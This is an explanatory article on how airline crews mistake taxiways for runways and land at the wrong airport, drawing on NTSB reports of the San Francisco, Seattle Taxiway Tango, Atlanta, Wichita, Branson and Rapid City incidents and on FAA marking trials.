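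The NTSB asked the FAA to find out how to make a closed runway more conspicuous when a parallel one stays open. *Lighted X Runway Closure Marker* (King, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) reports the FAA's flight tests. Sixteen pilots in eight aircraft flew approaches to a simulated runway at Cape May, New Jersey, by day and by night, and filled in a questionnaire after each pass. They preferred an X with 28-foot arms to one with 20-foot arms. At night they preferred a flash of one second on and half a second off, or 40 flashes a minute, compared with 12 for San Francisco's marker.

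The best brightness for the large X depended on whether pilots had to notice it or recognise its shape. In the night flights, it was easiest to notice from a distance at 2,000 candela, a measure of the light's intensity in a given direction. But pilots recognised the shape from furthest away when an incandescent version was set to 1,000 candela. The results of an earlier laboratory study, with 20 pilots and a scale model in a dark room, favoured 100 to 300 candela, and 2,000 caused glare. King and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to test markers in real conditions.

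These results should help a crew about to land on a closed runway. They are less informative about San Francisco, because the pilots at Cape May were flying towards the marked runway and knew they were there to judge an X. In a closer test, crews would approach the neighbouring runway without being warned about the X, and be asked afterwards whether they had seen one.

### Delta 521 had the same doubt and landed safely

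Nine aircraft flew the same approach after 28L closed and landed on 28R without trouble, so not every crew mistook the taxiway for the runway. The last, Delta 521, was a Boeing 737 that landed about four minutes before the Air Canada incident. The four airliners were already on taxiway C when it landed, in about the same positions as during the incident.

The Delta pilots knew that 28L was closed but still weren't sure what they were lined up with. The captain saw lights on the taxiway, but no aircraft, and thought the surface could have been a runway. He said later that the lights were in a straight line and could have passed for a centreline. The first officer couldn't find 28L because of the glare from the construction lights. In a statement written five days later, he said he had at first thought the construction was on a taxiway, that they might be lined up with 28L, and that the taxiway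 on the right could be 28R. The Air Canada captain also mistook the taxiway for 28R.

The Delta crew had kept using lateral navigation guidance, which follows a course to the runway calculated by the flight computer. The guidance showed that they were on course for 28R, however the lights looked. They then confirmed this by reading the painted "28R" at an estimated height of 300 feet. Four minutes later, Air Canada's crew were at the same height when they asked the controller about the lights, but they were approaching a taxiway, which had no runway number painted on it.

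Lateral guidance and knowledge of the runway closure could each explain why the Delta and Air Canada flights went differently, and a single pair of flights can't separate the two explanations. The Delta first officer credited lateral guidance, and Air Canada later changed its procedure to require it for lining up with 28R. But the Delta pilots also knew that one runway was closed, unlike the Air Canada crew, and may have been quicker to question the view for that reason, although this knowledge was not enough to make the scene clear.

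The Delta captain wrote that the sequenced flashers in 28R's approach lights would have made it obvious which runway was in use. They were off because the weather was clear, and in such weather controllers would normally have switched them on only if a pilot asked. His first officer telephoned the tower 40 to 50 minutes after the incident to suggest either having crews fly instrument approaches or turning on the lights of 28L. Although 28L was closed, lighting it would have restored the pattern that pilots expected.

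That call also makes the Delta pilots' accounts more convincing. Both pilots wrote their statements several days later, when they knew what had happened to the flight behind them, so hindsight could have made them remember more confusion than they felt. But the first officer called the same night, and the controller confirmed that a Delta pilot had reported difficulty telling 28R from taxiway C.

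### The untuned frequency, the notice and fatigue

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew mistaking taxiway C for the landing runway, because they had not reviewed the notices effectively and did not know 28L was closed. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's failure to tune the ILS frequency, expectation bias, fatigue, poor crew coordination, and the way Air Canada presented the approach procedure and the notices.

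According to the NTSB, the first officer missed the instruction to enter the frequency because it was in the middle of a paragraph on the second page of the chart, and because this was the only approach in Air Canada's A320 database that required pilots to enter one by hand. The captain did not catch the omission. Even with the frequency entered, one of them would have had to press a button to display the localizer. Before the second approach, the first officer suggested setting the frequency, the captain agreed, and they landed on 28R without difficulty.

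The notice that runway 28L was closed was on page 8 of a 27-page flight package. It had bold type and a red "NEW" label, but there was so much text around it that these did little to make it stand out. The pilots received a second warning in the cockpit at about 23:21, in a message of 14 unbroken lines of capital letters, with the closure at the end of line 8 and the start of line 9. Both remembered reading the message but not the part about the runway. They said the risks they discussed before the approach included darkness, traffic, terrain and their own alertness, but neither could recall whether they had discussed the closure.

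It was 02:56 in Toronto when the pilots flew over the taxiway. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours and had had less than six hours available for sleep the night before. The first officer had been awake for more than 12 hours. The NTSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the original mistake and to the delay in correcting it, because tired people find it harder to revise a belief when they get new information. It is impossible to tell from one flight how much fatigue contributed.

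The NTSB's finding on airport lighting is less satisfactory. It ruled lighting out as a factor because the lights on 28R and taxiway C met US regulations. But the same report describes how those lights reinforced the crew's mistake, and recommends research into better ways to mark a closed runway. Lighting that meets the regulations can still confuse pilots when one runway is dark and airliners are queuing on a taxiway beside the other. San Francisco's air traffic managers seem to have accepted this. After the incident, they told controllers to turn up the approach lights by one step whenever the adjacent arrival runway was closed, and to ask the first crew to arrive after dark whether the construction lights were distracting.

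### What the lost recording leaves open

The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours. Another crew flew the aircraft to Montreal the next morning, and that flight of about five hours would have recorded over the approach. The captain did not report the event to the airline's dispatcher until that afternoon, 16 hours after it happened, and he described it as lining up with the wrong runway. By the time senior managers understood how serious it was, the aircraft had flown for about 40 hours.

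The evidence of what the pilots knew, and when, therefore comes largely from interviews held a week or more later, and their accounts are not entirely consistent. In his first interview, the captain said that he had seen the notice about 28L before departure. About a month later, he added that he and the first officer had discussed it but had given it little weight because they expected to land before the closure. The first officer had earlier said that he couldn't recall whether they had discussed it. If the captain's later account is right, the crew knew about the closure but failed to reconsider it when the flight was running late.

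It is also unclear what made them go around. Several new cues appeared in the last six seconds before the throttles moved. The A340's crew switched on their landing lights, which lit up the taxiway and the tail of the 787 in front. The captain of that 787 asked on the radio where the Air Canada plane was going, then said it was on the taxiway. The Air Canada plane was also low enough for its own landing lights to show the aircraft below and the lack of runway markings. Its pilots could not name any of these cues as the trigger, and they did not recall hearing the radio calls. The captain's only explanation was that "things were not adding up". He said the first officer called for a go-around just as he began one himself.

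The recording might also have settled how much the pilots noticed the green lights during the approach. The controller told them that they had been lined up with the taxiway as soon as they began to climb away, so by the time of the interviews they had known for days what green lights would have meant. They may have noticed the colour and discounted it, as the NTSB believes, or registered it only faintly and given it more importance in retrospect. A recorded remark about the lights, or a long silence, would have been better evidence than either pilot's memory.

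## Why have crews landed on taxiways at Seattle, Atlanta and elsewhere?

In the San Francisco case, the crew was tired and the scene was unusual, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the mistake. Seattle-Tacoma International Airport (Sea-Tac) provides better evidence for separating the two, because pilots from at least five airlines have mistaken the same taxiway there for the same runway since 1999.

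### Taxiway Tango

Until October 1999, taxiway Tango at Sea-Tac was two unconnected stretches of pavement on the west side of the airport. The airport then joined them into a strip as long as the neighbouring runway, 16R. Two months later a crew nearly landed on the taxiway, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA.

AVweb's *Taxiway Or Runway* gives Taxiway Tango's size as 9,500 by 100 feet. Runway 16R was 9,426 by 150 feet. From the air they looked closer in width, because Tango's grey shoulders blend in with its concrete. An FAA technical note, *Identification Techniques to Reduce Confusion Between Taxiways and Adjacent Runways* (Patterson and Frierson, 2007), gives total pavement widths of 180 feet for the taxiway and 200 for the runway. It puts Tango 600 feet from 16R, whereas The Seattle Times' *Pilots Mistake Taxiway for Runway at Sea-Tac* (2005)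 puts it 400 feet away. Both could be right if the newspaper measured the gap between the edges of the pavement.

Tango also had a square end like a runway's, because the airport planned to expand on that side, and this end was level with the thresholds of both runways. Tango and 16R were pale concrete, while 16L was dark asphalt, which one pilot told The Seattle Times blended in with the parking area by the terminal. A crew looking for two parallel runways could therefore mistake 16R and Tango for the pair and land on Tango, the right-hand one. In 2004, 16L also had no approach lights, which the NTSB thought might encourage this mistake. Air Canada's captain made the same mistake at San Francisco, lining up one place too far to the right.

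The NTSB's reports and Patterson and Frierson's list together give eight dated events:

| Date | Aircraft | Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 1999 | Boeing 737 | Moved across to 16R | Intense glare |
| Dec 2, 2000 | Harbor Air Cessna 208 | Landed on Tango | Daylight, broken cloud |
| Mar 14, 2003 | American Airlines MD-80 | Landed on Tango | Wet pavement, glare |
| Jan 10, 2004 | Boeing 737 | Corrected late | Daylight |
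| Jan 19, 2004 | Air Canada Jazz Dash 8 | Landed on Tango | Dry pavement, glare and shadow |
| Feb 24, 2004 | Southwest Boeing 737 | Corrected late | Wet pavement, glare |
| Jan 30, 2005 | Southwest Boeing 737 | Went around from 250 feet | Wet, slightly shiny pavement |
| Dec 19, 2015 | Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 | Landed on Tango | Wet pavement, reflected sun |

The sources' totals differ by one. The NTSB's *Landing on taxiway, Boeing 737-3H4, January 30, 2005* (2005) calls that event the eighth, but it is only the seventh with a date. The missing event may involve a Boeing 757 that was just ahead of the 737 in December 1999. According to The Seattle Times, its pilot made the same mistake, but nobody formally documented it. Including the 757 brings the total to nine, with four landings and five late corrections. Other crews may have corrected themselves without telling anyone.

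All eight dated events happened between December and March. If every month were equally likely, the chance of this would be $(1/3)^8$, or about 1 in 6,600. Any other four consecutive months would have been just as striking, so a fairer figure is about 1 in 550. The season very probably matters, although part of the effect could come from more aircraft landing southward in winter.

Glare from the low sun is the likely reason. At Seattle's latitude, the midday sun in late December is only about 19 degrees above the horizon, and pilots landing to the south face it. Its light reflects off the pavement towards them and washes out the painted markings. Rain strengthens the reflection but isn't essential, since the pavement was dry when the Air Canada Jazz aircraft landed on Tango. That day, cloud shaded the near end of the airport while the sun shone to the south. The captain said the area around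 the approach end appeared as one dark colour (AIN, 2007). He had landed at Sea-Tac many times and knew that a large X stood off the end of Tango, but he flew over it without noticing it.

The Southwest crew in January 2005 did not mainly blame glare. They said that the taxiway's shape, size and colour had misled them.

Fatigue or poor briefing probably doesn't explain all of these events, because the crews came from different airlines and made the mistake under similar skies. But very few of the crews who saw Tango mistook it for a runway. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, puts Sea-Tac's traffic in 2015 at 312,000 takeoffs and landings a year. At that rate, the airport would have had about 780,000 landings in the five years to January 2005, though not all from the north, and crews are known to have made the mistake seven or eight times.

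### A new name and a late change of runway

Sea-Tac's third runway opened on November 20, 2008, according to *Third Runway 16R/34L*, a Port of Seattle memo (Shepherd, 2009). The new runway took the name 16R, and the old 16R, beside Taxiway Tango, became 16C. The "16R" of the early events and the "16C" of recent warnings are therefore the same runway. The renaming may have come before the opening, since a travel forum post, *SeaTac 3rd Runway* (crenshaw, 2006), dates it to an FAA chart of September 2006. The new runway also left Tango, previously the westernmost strip, between two runways.

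On the morning of December 19, 2015, Alaska Airlines flight 27 was approaching the new runway 16R with 153 people aboard. About five miles out, the controller offered the crew runway 16C, which had recently opened, and they accepted. They landed on taxiway Tango instead, and neither they nor the controller noticed until afterwards, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

The captain told investigators that taxiway Tango and runways 16C and 16R were wet and reflected the sun, while runway 16L was in shadow and hard to see. He also noted that 16L is closer to 16C than 16C is to 16R. A pilot could therefore mistake 16C for the left runway and Tango for the middle one.

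The first officer had retuned the captain's ILS to 16C. It showed the aircraft at the correct height but off to one side. This puzzled him and he mentioned it in passing, but he did not pursue it because they seemed to be lined up with the runway. Two earlier crews also had the localizer available. The American Airlines pilots in 2003 followed it until they came out of cloud about five miles from the runway, then continued by eye. The Southwest first officer in 2005 had it on display but stopped checking it once he picked out a surface to land on. Air Canada's crew at San Francisco never tuned the localizer, but the Seattle cases show that tuning it is not enough. Someone has to keep checking it, and the crew has to go around if it disagrees with the view outside.

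KIRO 7, citing the Puget Sound Business Journal, reported that the airport had repaved a runway days before and that the new surface lacked the usual black tyre marks. Pilots in the early events had described Tango's concrete as newer and brighter. If the repaved runway was 16C, which the Port of Seattle rebuilt in 2015, newer pavement can't explain why Tango stood out that morning.

### Crosses, lights and warnings

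In May 2000, Sea-Tac tried its first remedy, a small X about 200 feet off the north end of Taxiway Tango. The Harbor Air Cessna landed on the taxiway that December. In May 2003, after the American Airlines landing, the airport put up a yellow X 24 feet wide. It added a lighted X on January 26, 2004, a week after the Air Canada Jazz landing.

Four weeks later a Southwest crew nearly landed on Tango anyway. They said they couldn't see the lighted X until they were half a mile from the taxiway, and couldn't see the runway's dim centreline lights at all. The airport's recorded broadcast to pilots also lacked its usual warning about Tango that day.

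Late in 2004 the airport added flashing lights at the runway ends. A crew lined up with Tango would be off to one side, where these lights are hard to see, and the Southwest pilots in January 2005 noticed them only on their second approach. The yellow X did help, because the first officer saw it at about 500 feet and decided to go around.

In February 2006, Patterson and Frierson's team flew nine approaches to Tango in an FAA Boeing 727 to test other remedies. They saw a raised, flashing X from 4.5 nautical miles, and strips of orange and white artificial turf from about 5. These distances are probably optimistic, because the weather was clear and the observers knew what to look for, unlike the crew who had seen a lighted X only at half a mile. Green turf blended with the grass, so it could make a wide taxiway look narrower.

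The NTSB wanted the airport to paint "TAXIWAY" in large letters on the concrete, with a wavy "serpentine" centreline between the words. FAA officials replied that nobody would see paint on wet, shiny pavement, and trials at Sea-Tac in February 2005 seemed to support them. The NTSB objected that the FAA had tested only small strips on the dark shoulders. The FAA was probably right about days of strong glare, but the Southwest crew had seen a yellow X a month before the trials, so large letters might have warned them too.

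According to KING 5's *Plane lands on taxiway instead of runway at Sea-Tac Airport*, airport officials said the last taxiway landing before 2015 was in 2004. It isn't clear that the remedies explain the eleven-year gap, because runway 16L also had approach lights by 2006 and a third runway shared the traffic from 2008.

The FAA still warns pilots about Taxiway Tango in an alert with its *ILS or LOC RWY 16C* (2026), the approach chart for May and June 2026. The alert mentions the taxiway's "runway-like appearance", wet pavement and reflections from a low sun, and advises crews to track the localizer until they have verified the runway by eye. The FAA kept the alert in the edition that took effect on July 9, 2026, and includes a similar one with its *Bay Visual RWY 16R/C/L* (2026).

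### Has paint worked at other airports?

The NTSB based its case for paint on Palm Springs, Las Vegas and Tucson, where airport staff said paint had reduced or ended taxiway landings. Patterson and Frierson's appendix provides a check, listing 267 events at 110 US airports up to August 2007. Most of the events are dated, and some happened at two other airports that painted their taxiways.

| Airport | Markings | Listed events afterwards |
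|---|---|---|
| Palm Springs | "TAXI" twice and serpentine lines, 1995 | 5, from 1996 to 2007 |
| Las Vegas | "TAXI ONLY" and a serpentine line, 1997 | None after November 5, 1997 |
| Tucson | "TAXI", then a serpentine line in 1997 | 3, from 2002 to 2005 |
| Palm Beach | "TAXIWAY" in three places, March 2006 | 16 in 17 months |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | "TAXI ONLY", a serpentine line and a large "A", by June 2006 | 1, in December 2006 |

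The best before-and-after evidence comes from Las Vegas. Five aircraft landed on a taxiway in the first two weeks after a new parallel runway opened, and about one a day lined up with the taxiway while the airport was arranging the painting. The landings then stopped. Even here, some of the improvement may have come from pilots getting used to the new layout.

Palm Springs had almost 20 taxiway landings by 1995, even though it had painted "TAXIWAY" about 4,000 feet down the taxiway. It then painted "TAXI" where pilots were touching down, and staff reported far fewer taxiway landings, with none in the four years to 2004. The appendix lists none of the earlier landings, so it must be missing many events. It can show that mistakes continued after the painting, but not how much the rate fell.

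The results were most clearly disappointing at Palm Beach, which had 13 events in the 17 months before the painting and 16 after it. The FAA team's visits may have encouraged people to report more, and the sun had faded the yellow letters so much that the team sometimes couldn't see them.

Painted warnings are of limited use because pilots can't see them from far away. At Lincoln, the team could see "TAXI ONLY" from 2 nautical miles and the serpentine line from 1.6. An airliner approaching at about 140 knots would cover those distances in 51 and 41 seconds. A crew on a long straight approach has usually lined up by then, so they would have to reconsider after seeing the paint. Paint can also mislead pilots. From the air, Lincoln's large "A" looked like one of the arrowheads painted before some runway thresholds, and the team recommended removing it.

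Patterson and Frierson conclude that the most common factor in taxiway landings is a taxiway with a square end, usually built that way to allow for future expansion. Their evidence comes from airports that have had this problem, so to measure the effect they would also need to know how many square-ended taxiways nobody has landed on.

### Atlanta, October 2009

At 06:05 on October 19, 2009, more than an hour before dawn, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 from Rio de Janeiro landed on taxiway M at Atlanta, 200 feet to the right of runway 27R. None of the 194 people aboard was hurt. The taxiway was 75 feet wide, half the width of the runway, and had blue edge lights. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* explains how the crew could still mistake it for a runway.

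The runway's edge and centreline lights were at the lowest of five settings, which was normal for a clear night. But the control system automatically set the taxiway's edge lights to maximum, and the controllers could not turn them down. The nearer part of the taxiway also had new LED lights, which look brighter than conventional lamps of the same measured intensity. The captain said he had lined up on "the next brightest set of lights". Signs along both sides of the taxiway also looked white from the air, like runway edge lights, and a row of alternating green and amber lights resembled a runway centreline.

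He had little time to choose. The crew had prepared for runway 27L, then 26R, then 27L again. Near the start of the final descent, the controller offered them 27R and they accepted. They landed 1 minute and 40 seconds later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2011). They had not briefed an approach to 27R and didn't know that its approach lights and localizer were off. The first officer spent the final approach trying to tune an ILS that wasn't available.

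Both pilots were also exhausted. A third pilot had fallen ill, so they had flown through the night without their usual breaks. The captain had been awake for more than 22 hours and the first officer for at least 14. Before the descent, the captain named exhaustion as the greatest threat to the approach. About four seconds before touchdown, he realised that they were landing on a taxiway, and he said afterwards that he had fixated on the glidepath lights. Those lights stood to the right of runway 27R, between it and taxiway M, so they were to the left of an aircraft lined up with the taxiway, as at San Francisco.

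The NTSB named fatigue as the reason the crew failed to identify the runway. It listed the late change, the missing approach aids and the taxiway's signs and mixed lighting as contributing factors. The evidence about the lights is better than at San Francisco, because investigators flew the approach again with the same settings. They could not identify the runway's centreline lights from a distance and could barely see them at 500 feet. The taxiway's edge lights did not look blue until about that height. When the approach lights or the ILS were on, it was obvious if the aircraft was not lined up with the runway. The investigators knew about the taxiway, so the flights can't show how often a rested crew would have made the mistake.

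The controller had no automatic warning either, because the tower's surface radar had no alert for taxiway landings.

### Pullman, Philadelphia and Abaco

Two later cases also involved missing runway lights. In 2017, a crew landed on the taxiway at Pullman-Moscow Regional Airport in Washington State when the runway was dark. The taxiway's blue lights had looked dim white to them. At Philadelphia in 2018, lights on the intended runway were out of service when an aircraft lined up with a taxiway that had four other aircraft on it.

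In the most recent case, a private jet apparently landed on a taxiway at Marsh Harbour in the Bahamas on June 2, 2026, according to The Tribune's *AAIA probes private jet taxiway landing in Abaco* (2026). An official of a Bahamian weather and aviation network said a smaller aircraft already on the taxiway had to move onto the grass to avoid a collision. Nobody reported any injuries. By June 8, Bahamian accident investigators had confirmed they were investigating the landing but had given no cause, so it is too early to say whether the taxiway's appearance played any part.

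### The features that recur

At Seattle, Atlanta and San Francisco, the taxiway was parallel to the cleared runway and to its right as the crew saw it. A taxiway probably has to be beside the runway for crews to make this kind of mistake, because they must be looking in roughly the right place. It may be a coincidence that all three taxiways were on the right.

A taxiway's similarity to the runway in length and width matters most by day. The pavement of Seattle's Taxiway Tango was 90 percent as wide as the runway's. Atlanta's taxiway was only half as wide as the runway, but it still misled a crew in the dark, when they could judge it only by its lights.

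Glare, wet pavement and missing runway lights all make the runway harder to recognise. At Seattle, sunlight on the pavement hid the paint and made taxiway Tango the most visible strip at the airport. At Atlanta, the approach lights were off and the taxiway's lights were brighter than the runway's. In both places the crew chose the brightest strip near where they expected the runway to be.

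## How do airline crews land at the wrong airport?

A crew that lands at the wrong airport lands on a real runway, but miles from the right one. The NTSB investigated three such landings by large US-operated jets between 2013 and 2016. All three happened in clear weather with 10 miles' visibility, and each crew had set up the navigation equipment for the correct airport.

| | Wichita, Kansas, 2013 | Branson, Missouri, 2014 | Rapid City, South Dakota, 2016 |
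|---|---|---|---|
| Intended runway | 19L, 12,000 ft long | 14, 7,140 by 150 ft | 14, 8,701 by 150 ft |
| Runway used | 18, 6,101 by 100 ft | 12, 3,738 by 100 ft | 13, 13,497 by 300 ft |
| Distance between airports | About 7.5 nm | 6 nm | 6.3 nm |
| Lights at the intended runway | Glidepath lights, approach lights with flashers | Glidepath lights, flashing end lights, bright edge lights | Glidepath lights, flashing end lights, bright edge lights |
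| Lights at the runway used | Glidepath lights, approach lights with flashers | Flashing end lights, medium edge lights | Glidepath lights, flashing end lights, bright edge lights, approach lights with flashers |

### Wichita: a 747 on a runway half as long

On the night of November 20, 2013, a Boeing 747 Dreamlifter, a converted freighter that Atlas Air flew for Boeing, was approaching McConnell Air Force Base from the north. The captain planned to land by eye, with an RNAV approach (a course of stored waypoints, flown here using GPS) as a backup. He had flown there three times before. In his briefing, he told the first officer that he expected to be too high and the runway would be hard to see unless its lights were turned up bright.

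At 21:18:45 the aircraft was at 3,900 feet, 12 miles north of McConnell but only 4.6 miles north of Colonel James Jabara Airport. The McConnell tower cleared it to land 20 seconds later. Both pilots saw a well-lit runway roughly where they expected McConnell to be. The captain disconnected the autopilot, abandoned the RNAV approach and flew towards the lights. According to the NTSB, neither pilot checked the airport's position on the instruments after that. They touched down at Jabara 93 seconds after the clearance.

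The captain's expectations probably made the wrong runway more convincing. A straight line from 3,900 feet down to Jabara slopes at about 5 degrees, while a normal approach slopes at 3 degrees, so the aircraft was about 1,000 feet too high for the runway ahead. That could have been a warning, but he had predicted that the aircraft would be high. He was also looking for bright lights, and he saw some at Jabara. Both pilots knew that McConnell's other runway was closed, so they had reason to expect a single lit runway, which is what Jabara has. Knowing about the closure may therefore have made it harder for them to notice they were at the wrong airport, although knowing about the runway closure at San Francisco would have helped the crew there.

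The captain had set his navigation display to a range of 5 nautical miles, which left McConnell off the screen. Its absence was some evidence of the mistake, because if the runway less than five miles ahead had been their destination, the display should have shown it. But he would have had to look at the display and notice that something was missing.

The first officer's main flight display had also started to malfunction, so he was checking its readings against the captain's. An Atlas Air vice president said in a training video that the faults had made the pilots sceptical of the automation, according to AIN's *Atlas Identifies Causes of 747’s Landing at Wrong Airport* (2014). The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to identify the airport and runway, with their failure to cross-check as a contributing factor. It did not include the faults in the probable cause.

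The pilots discovered the mistake after touchdown, when the runway seemed too short and the surroundings unfamiliar. About a minute after they landed, the McConnell controller reminded them to check that their wheels were down. They replied that they had landed at "the other airport", but at first they thought it was Beech Factory Airport, a third airport nearby. The captain recalled warning about the neighbouring airports in his briefing, but the first officer didn't remember the warning.

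### Branson: six minutes without checking the displays

On January 12, 2014, Southwest Airlines flight 4013, a Boeing 737 with 131 people aboard, was flying to Branson Airport after dark. The crew had prepared carefully, marking rings 5 and 10 miles from the airport on their navigation displays, and the captain had set up a separate readout of the distance to it. The pilots and an airline dispatcher in the spare cockpit seat compared the displays with the lights on the ground.

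At 18:01:57 the first officer saw an airport beacon but no runway. Nine seconds later the captain saw bright white lights near the beacon. They were looking at M. Graham Clark Downtown Airport, 6 nautical miles north of their destination.

The approach controller then unintentionally reinforced the mistake by telling the crew the airport was at 11 o'clock and 15 miles away. According to the NTSB, this was closer to the position of Downtown Airport than to that of Branson Airport, which was at 10 o'clock and almost 20 miles away. Six seconds after the controller's call, the captain reported the field in sight. FAA rules called for the controller to give the position of any nearby airport that might cause confusion, but the controller did not mention Downtown Airport.

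The crew landed about six minutes later without referring to the navigation guidance again. The NTSB safety alert *Landing at the Wrong Airport* notes that the correct airport was on the crew's cockpit displays. The captain was using a head-up display, a transparent screen that overlays flight data on the view outside, in a mode without navigation guidance. The Southwest crew had four times as long to catch their mistake as the Dreamlifter crew, who had a minute and a half, so lack of time doesn't explain both cases.

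The altimeter reading was also a late clue. The first officer had briefed a touchdown elevation of 1,278 feet above sea level, but Downtown Airport is at 940 feet. The aircraft was still 338 feet above the ground when it descended through the elevation of Branson's runway. At a normal rate of descent, that would have been about half a minute before touchdown.

The lighting's contribution is less clear. To save money, Branson's tower controller kept the runway edge lights off until he heard that an aircraft was coming. He said he turned them on after a call at 18:00:10, almost two minutes before the first officer saw the beacon, but no recording exists to confirm this. If he was right, both runways were lit when the crew made their choice. HeraldNet's *Wrong-airport pilots confused by lights* reports that the pilots told investigators they saw Downtown Airport's beacon and runway lights first.

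The captain realised during the landing roll that the runway was too short and said, "This ain't it." The crew braked as hard as they could and stopped about 300 feet from the end of the pavement. The captain then called the Branson tower and said he assumed he was not at their airport.

### Why the nearer runway looks right

Professional pilots can mistake a 6,101-foot runway for a 12,000-foot one because, from several miles away, how long a runway looks depends much more on its distance than on its actual length.

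Suppose an aircraft is at height $h$ above a runway of length $L$, at a distance $D$ that is much greater than $L$. The line of sight to the near end points down at an angle of about $h/D$, and the line to the far end at about $h/(D+L)$. The runway therefore takes up a vertical angle of roughly

$$\alpha \approx \frac{hL}{D^2}$$

in the windscreen, measured in radians. Doubling the length doubles the angle, but halving the distance quadruples it.

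When the Dreamlifter was 4.6 miles from Jabara and 12 miles from McConnell, Jabara's runway would have spanned about 1.1 degrees of the crew's view and McConnell's about 0.3. Jabara's runway, though shorter, would have looked more than three times as long. The crew could have judged its actual length only if they had known how far away it was, and they believed it was McConnell's.

Pilots can't identify a runway by its width either, because a runway half as long and half as wide looks the same from half the distance and half the height. If they already believe they know which runway they are looking at, they may mistake the smaller one for the larger one further away.

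The neighbouring airport also has to be in a plausible direction. An aircraft arriving from the north reaches Jabara before McConnell. At Branson and Rapid City, the wrong airport's position was even more plausible because the published approach led past it. The waypoint where the final descent begins was about 2 miles from Downtown Airport on the Branson approach and 1.2 miles from Ellsworth Air Force Base on the Rapid City approach.

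Branson's waypoint was 5.2 miles from the runway, so an airport 6 miles short of the destination was near where the crew expected to begin their final descent. A crew following the procedure would pass the wrong airport at only about 1,600 to 2,100 feet above its runway, while looking for a runway ahead. The runways at each pair of airports also pointed in similar directions, so the crew needed little or no unusual turn to line up with the wrong one.

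### Rapid City: the errors the crew could have read

Delta Air Lines flight 2845, an Airbus A320 with 129 people aboard, landed at Ellsworth instead of Rapid City on July 7, 2016, about four minutes after sunset. The NTSB gives the coordinates of both airports, so one can calculate how far the navigation readings differed from those for a landing at Rapid City.

Ellsworth is 6.0 minutes of latitude north of Rapid City Regional Airport and 2.8 minutes of longitude west. A minute of latitude is one nautical mile, and at this latitude a minute of longitude is about 0.72. The separation is therefore

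$$D=\sqrt{6.0^2+(2.8\times0.72)^2}\approx6.3\text{ nautical miles}$$

The final-descent waypoint, on the extended centreline of Rapid City's runway 14, was 1.2 miles southwest of Ellsworth and directly beside it. An aircraft at Ellsworth was therefore about 1.2 miles to the left of the intended centreline, and the bearing to Rapid City differed from the runway's heading by

$$\theta=\arcsin(1.2/6.3)\approx11^\circ$$

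| Reading | Passing the waypoint correctly | On the ground at Ellsworth |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance from Rapid City's centreline | 0 | 1.2 nm left |
| Bearing to Rapid City, compared with its runway's heading | 0° | 11° to the right |
| Altitude | 4,900 ft | 3,276 ft, or 1,624 ft too low |

These differences are large, but they developed late. The two runways' extended centrelines came close together north of Ellsworth. About 5 miles from the base, the aircraft was close to both lines, and the first officer correctly saw on his display that they were on the line to Rapid City. A single check of the display could therefore confirm the intended course even though the captain was looking at the wrong runway.

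The next error was in height. The aircraft flew almost level at 4,900 feet until 20:40:45, as the Rapid City procedure required, but then descended before reaching the waypoint. About 3 miles from Ellsworth's runway it was at 4,600 feet, 300 feet too low for Rapid City, and began to descend rapidly. At 20:41:25 it was 1.5 miles from Ellsworth's runway and 8 miles from Rapid City. The distance to Rapid City was probably the easiest sign of the mistake to notice, because the runway in front of the pilots was plainly not 8 miles away.

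By then the captain had disconnected the autopilot and told the first officer to clear the flight director, the display that shows which way to steer. The crew recognised the mistake just before touchdown and judged it safer to land than to climb away.

This crew had discussed the nearby air base, Ellsworth, in their briefing, and Delta's chart warned that pilots could mistake either airport for the other. The controller also told them to use caution for Ellsworth, "six miles northwest of Rapid City Regional". They misheard this as the usual report of their distance from the runway, which strengthened their belief that Rapid City's runway was 6 miles ahead. When the first officer asked whether the captain had the right airport in sight, the captain answered, "I hope I do." Neither pilot asked the controller. Under FAA rules, the controller should have given the base's direction and distance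 from the aircraft, which would have been harder to misunderstand.

In May 2015, after the Wichita and Branson landings, the NTSB recommended that controllers withhold a landing clearance until the aircraft had passed every airport that pilots might confuse with the destination (Flight Safety Foundation, *Correcting Wrong-Airport Landings*). Both the Dreamlifter and the Southwest 737 had received their clearances while the wrong airport was still ahead. If they had still been waiting for clearance, the pilots would have had a reason to speak to the tower before landing. The rule would not have kept them from mistaking one airport for the other, though, and a crew could still have flown low over the wrong airport while waiting.

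### Other airports that crews have confused

Rapid City is the best evidence that the layout matters as well as the crew. The NTSB found about 600 voluntary reports of wrong-airport landings or near-landings over 20 years, and in six of them pilots mistook Ellsworth for Rapid City. Another Airbus crew landed at Ellsworth by mistake in 2004, and a business jet did so in 2015. Staff at the base said the confusion was still fairly common, but that controllers or pilots usually corrected it in time.

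An Associated Press review, reported in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB issues safety alert on wrong airport landings*, found at least 150 wrong-airport cases over about two decades, 35 of which ended in landings. That total is much lower than 600, but the review used government data and news reports, and the true number of landings is probably higher, according to the article.

Crews can also mistake a new airport for their destination before it opens. On April 4, 2021, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 freighter bound for Ndola, Zambia, landed at Copperbelt International Airport, which was still under construction about 15 kilometres from the existing airport. According to *Ethiopian Airlines lands at the wrong airport* (Thomas, 2021), construction workers signalled to the crew that the aircraft wasn't expected, and the crew taxied back to the runway and took off again.

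Ethiopian Airlines' *Statement on Incident ET 3891/ B737-800F* (2021) suggests that the mistake may have happened partly because the runways at the two airports had the same orientation and nobody had issued a notice to pilots about the new one. A Zambian transport official, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, instead emphasised that the pilot landed by sight after learning that radar could not detect him. Both explanations came soon after the landing, from organisations with an interest in how the blame was shared.

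The official also said that a second Ethiopian Airlines aircraft, carrying passengers, almost landed at the unfinished airport hours later, according to AskNigeria's *Zambia launches investigation after plane lands on unfinished runway*. Two mistakes in a day make a purely personal lapse less likely. But they don't show how much the runway's appearance contributed, because crews from the same airline may have lacked the same information.

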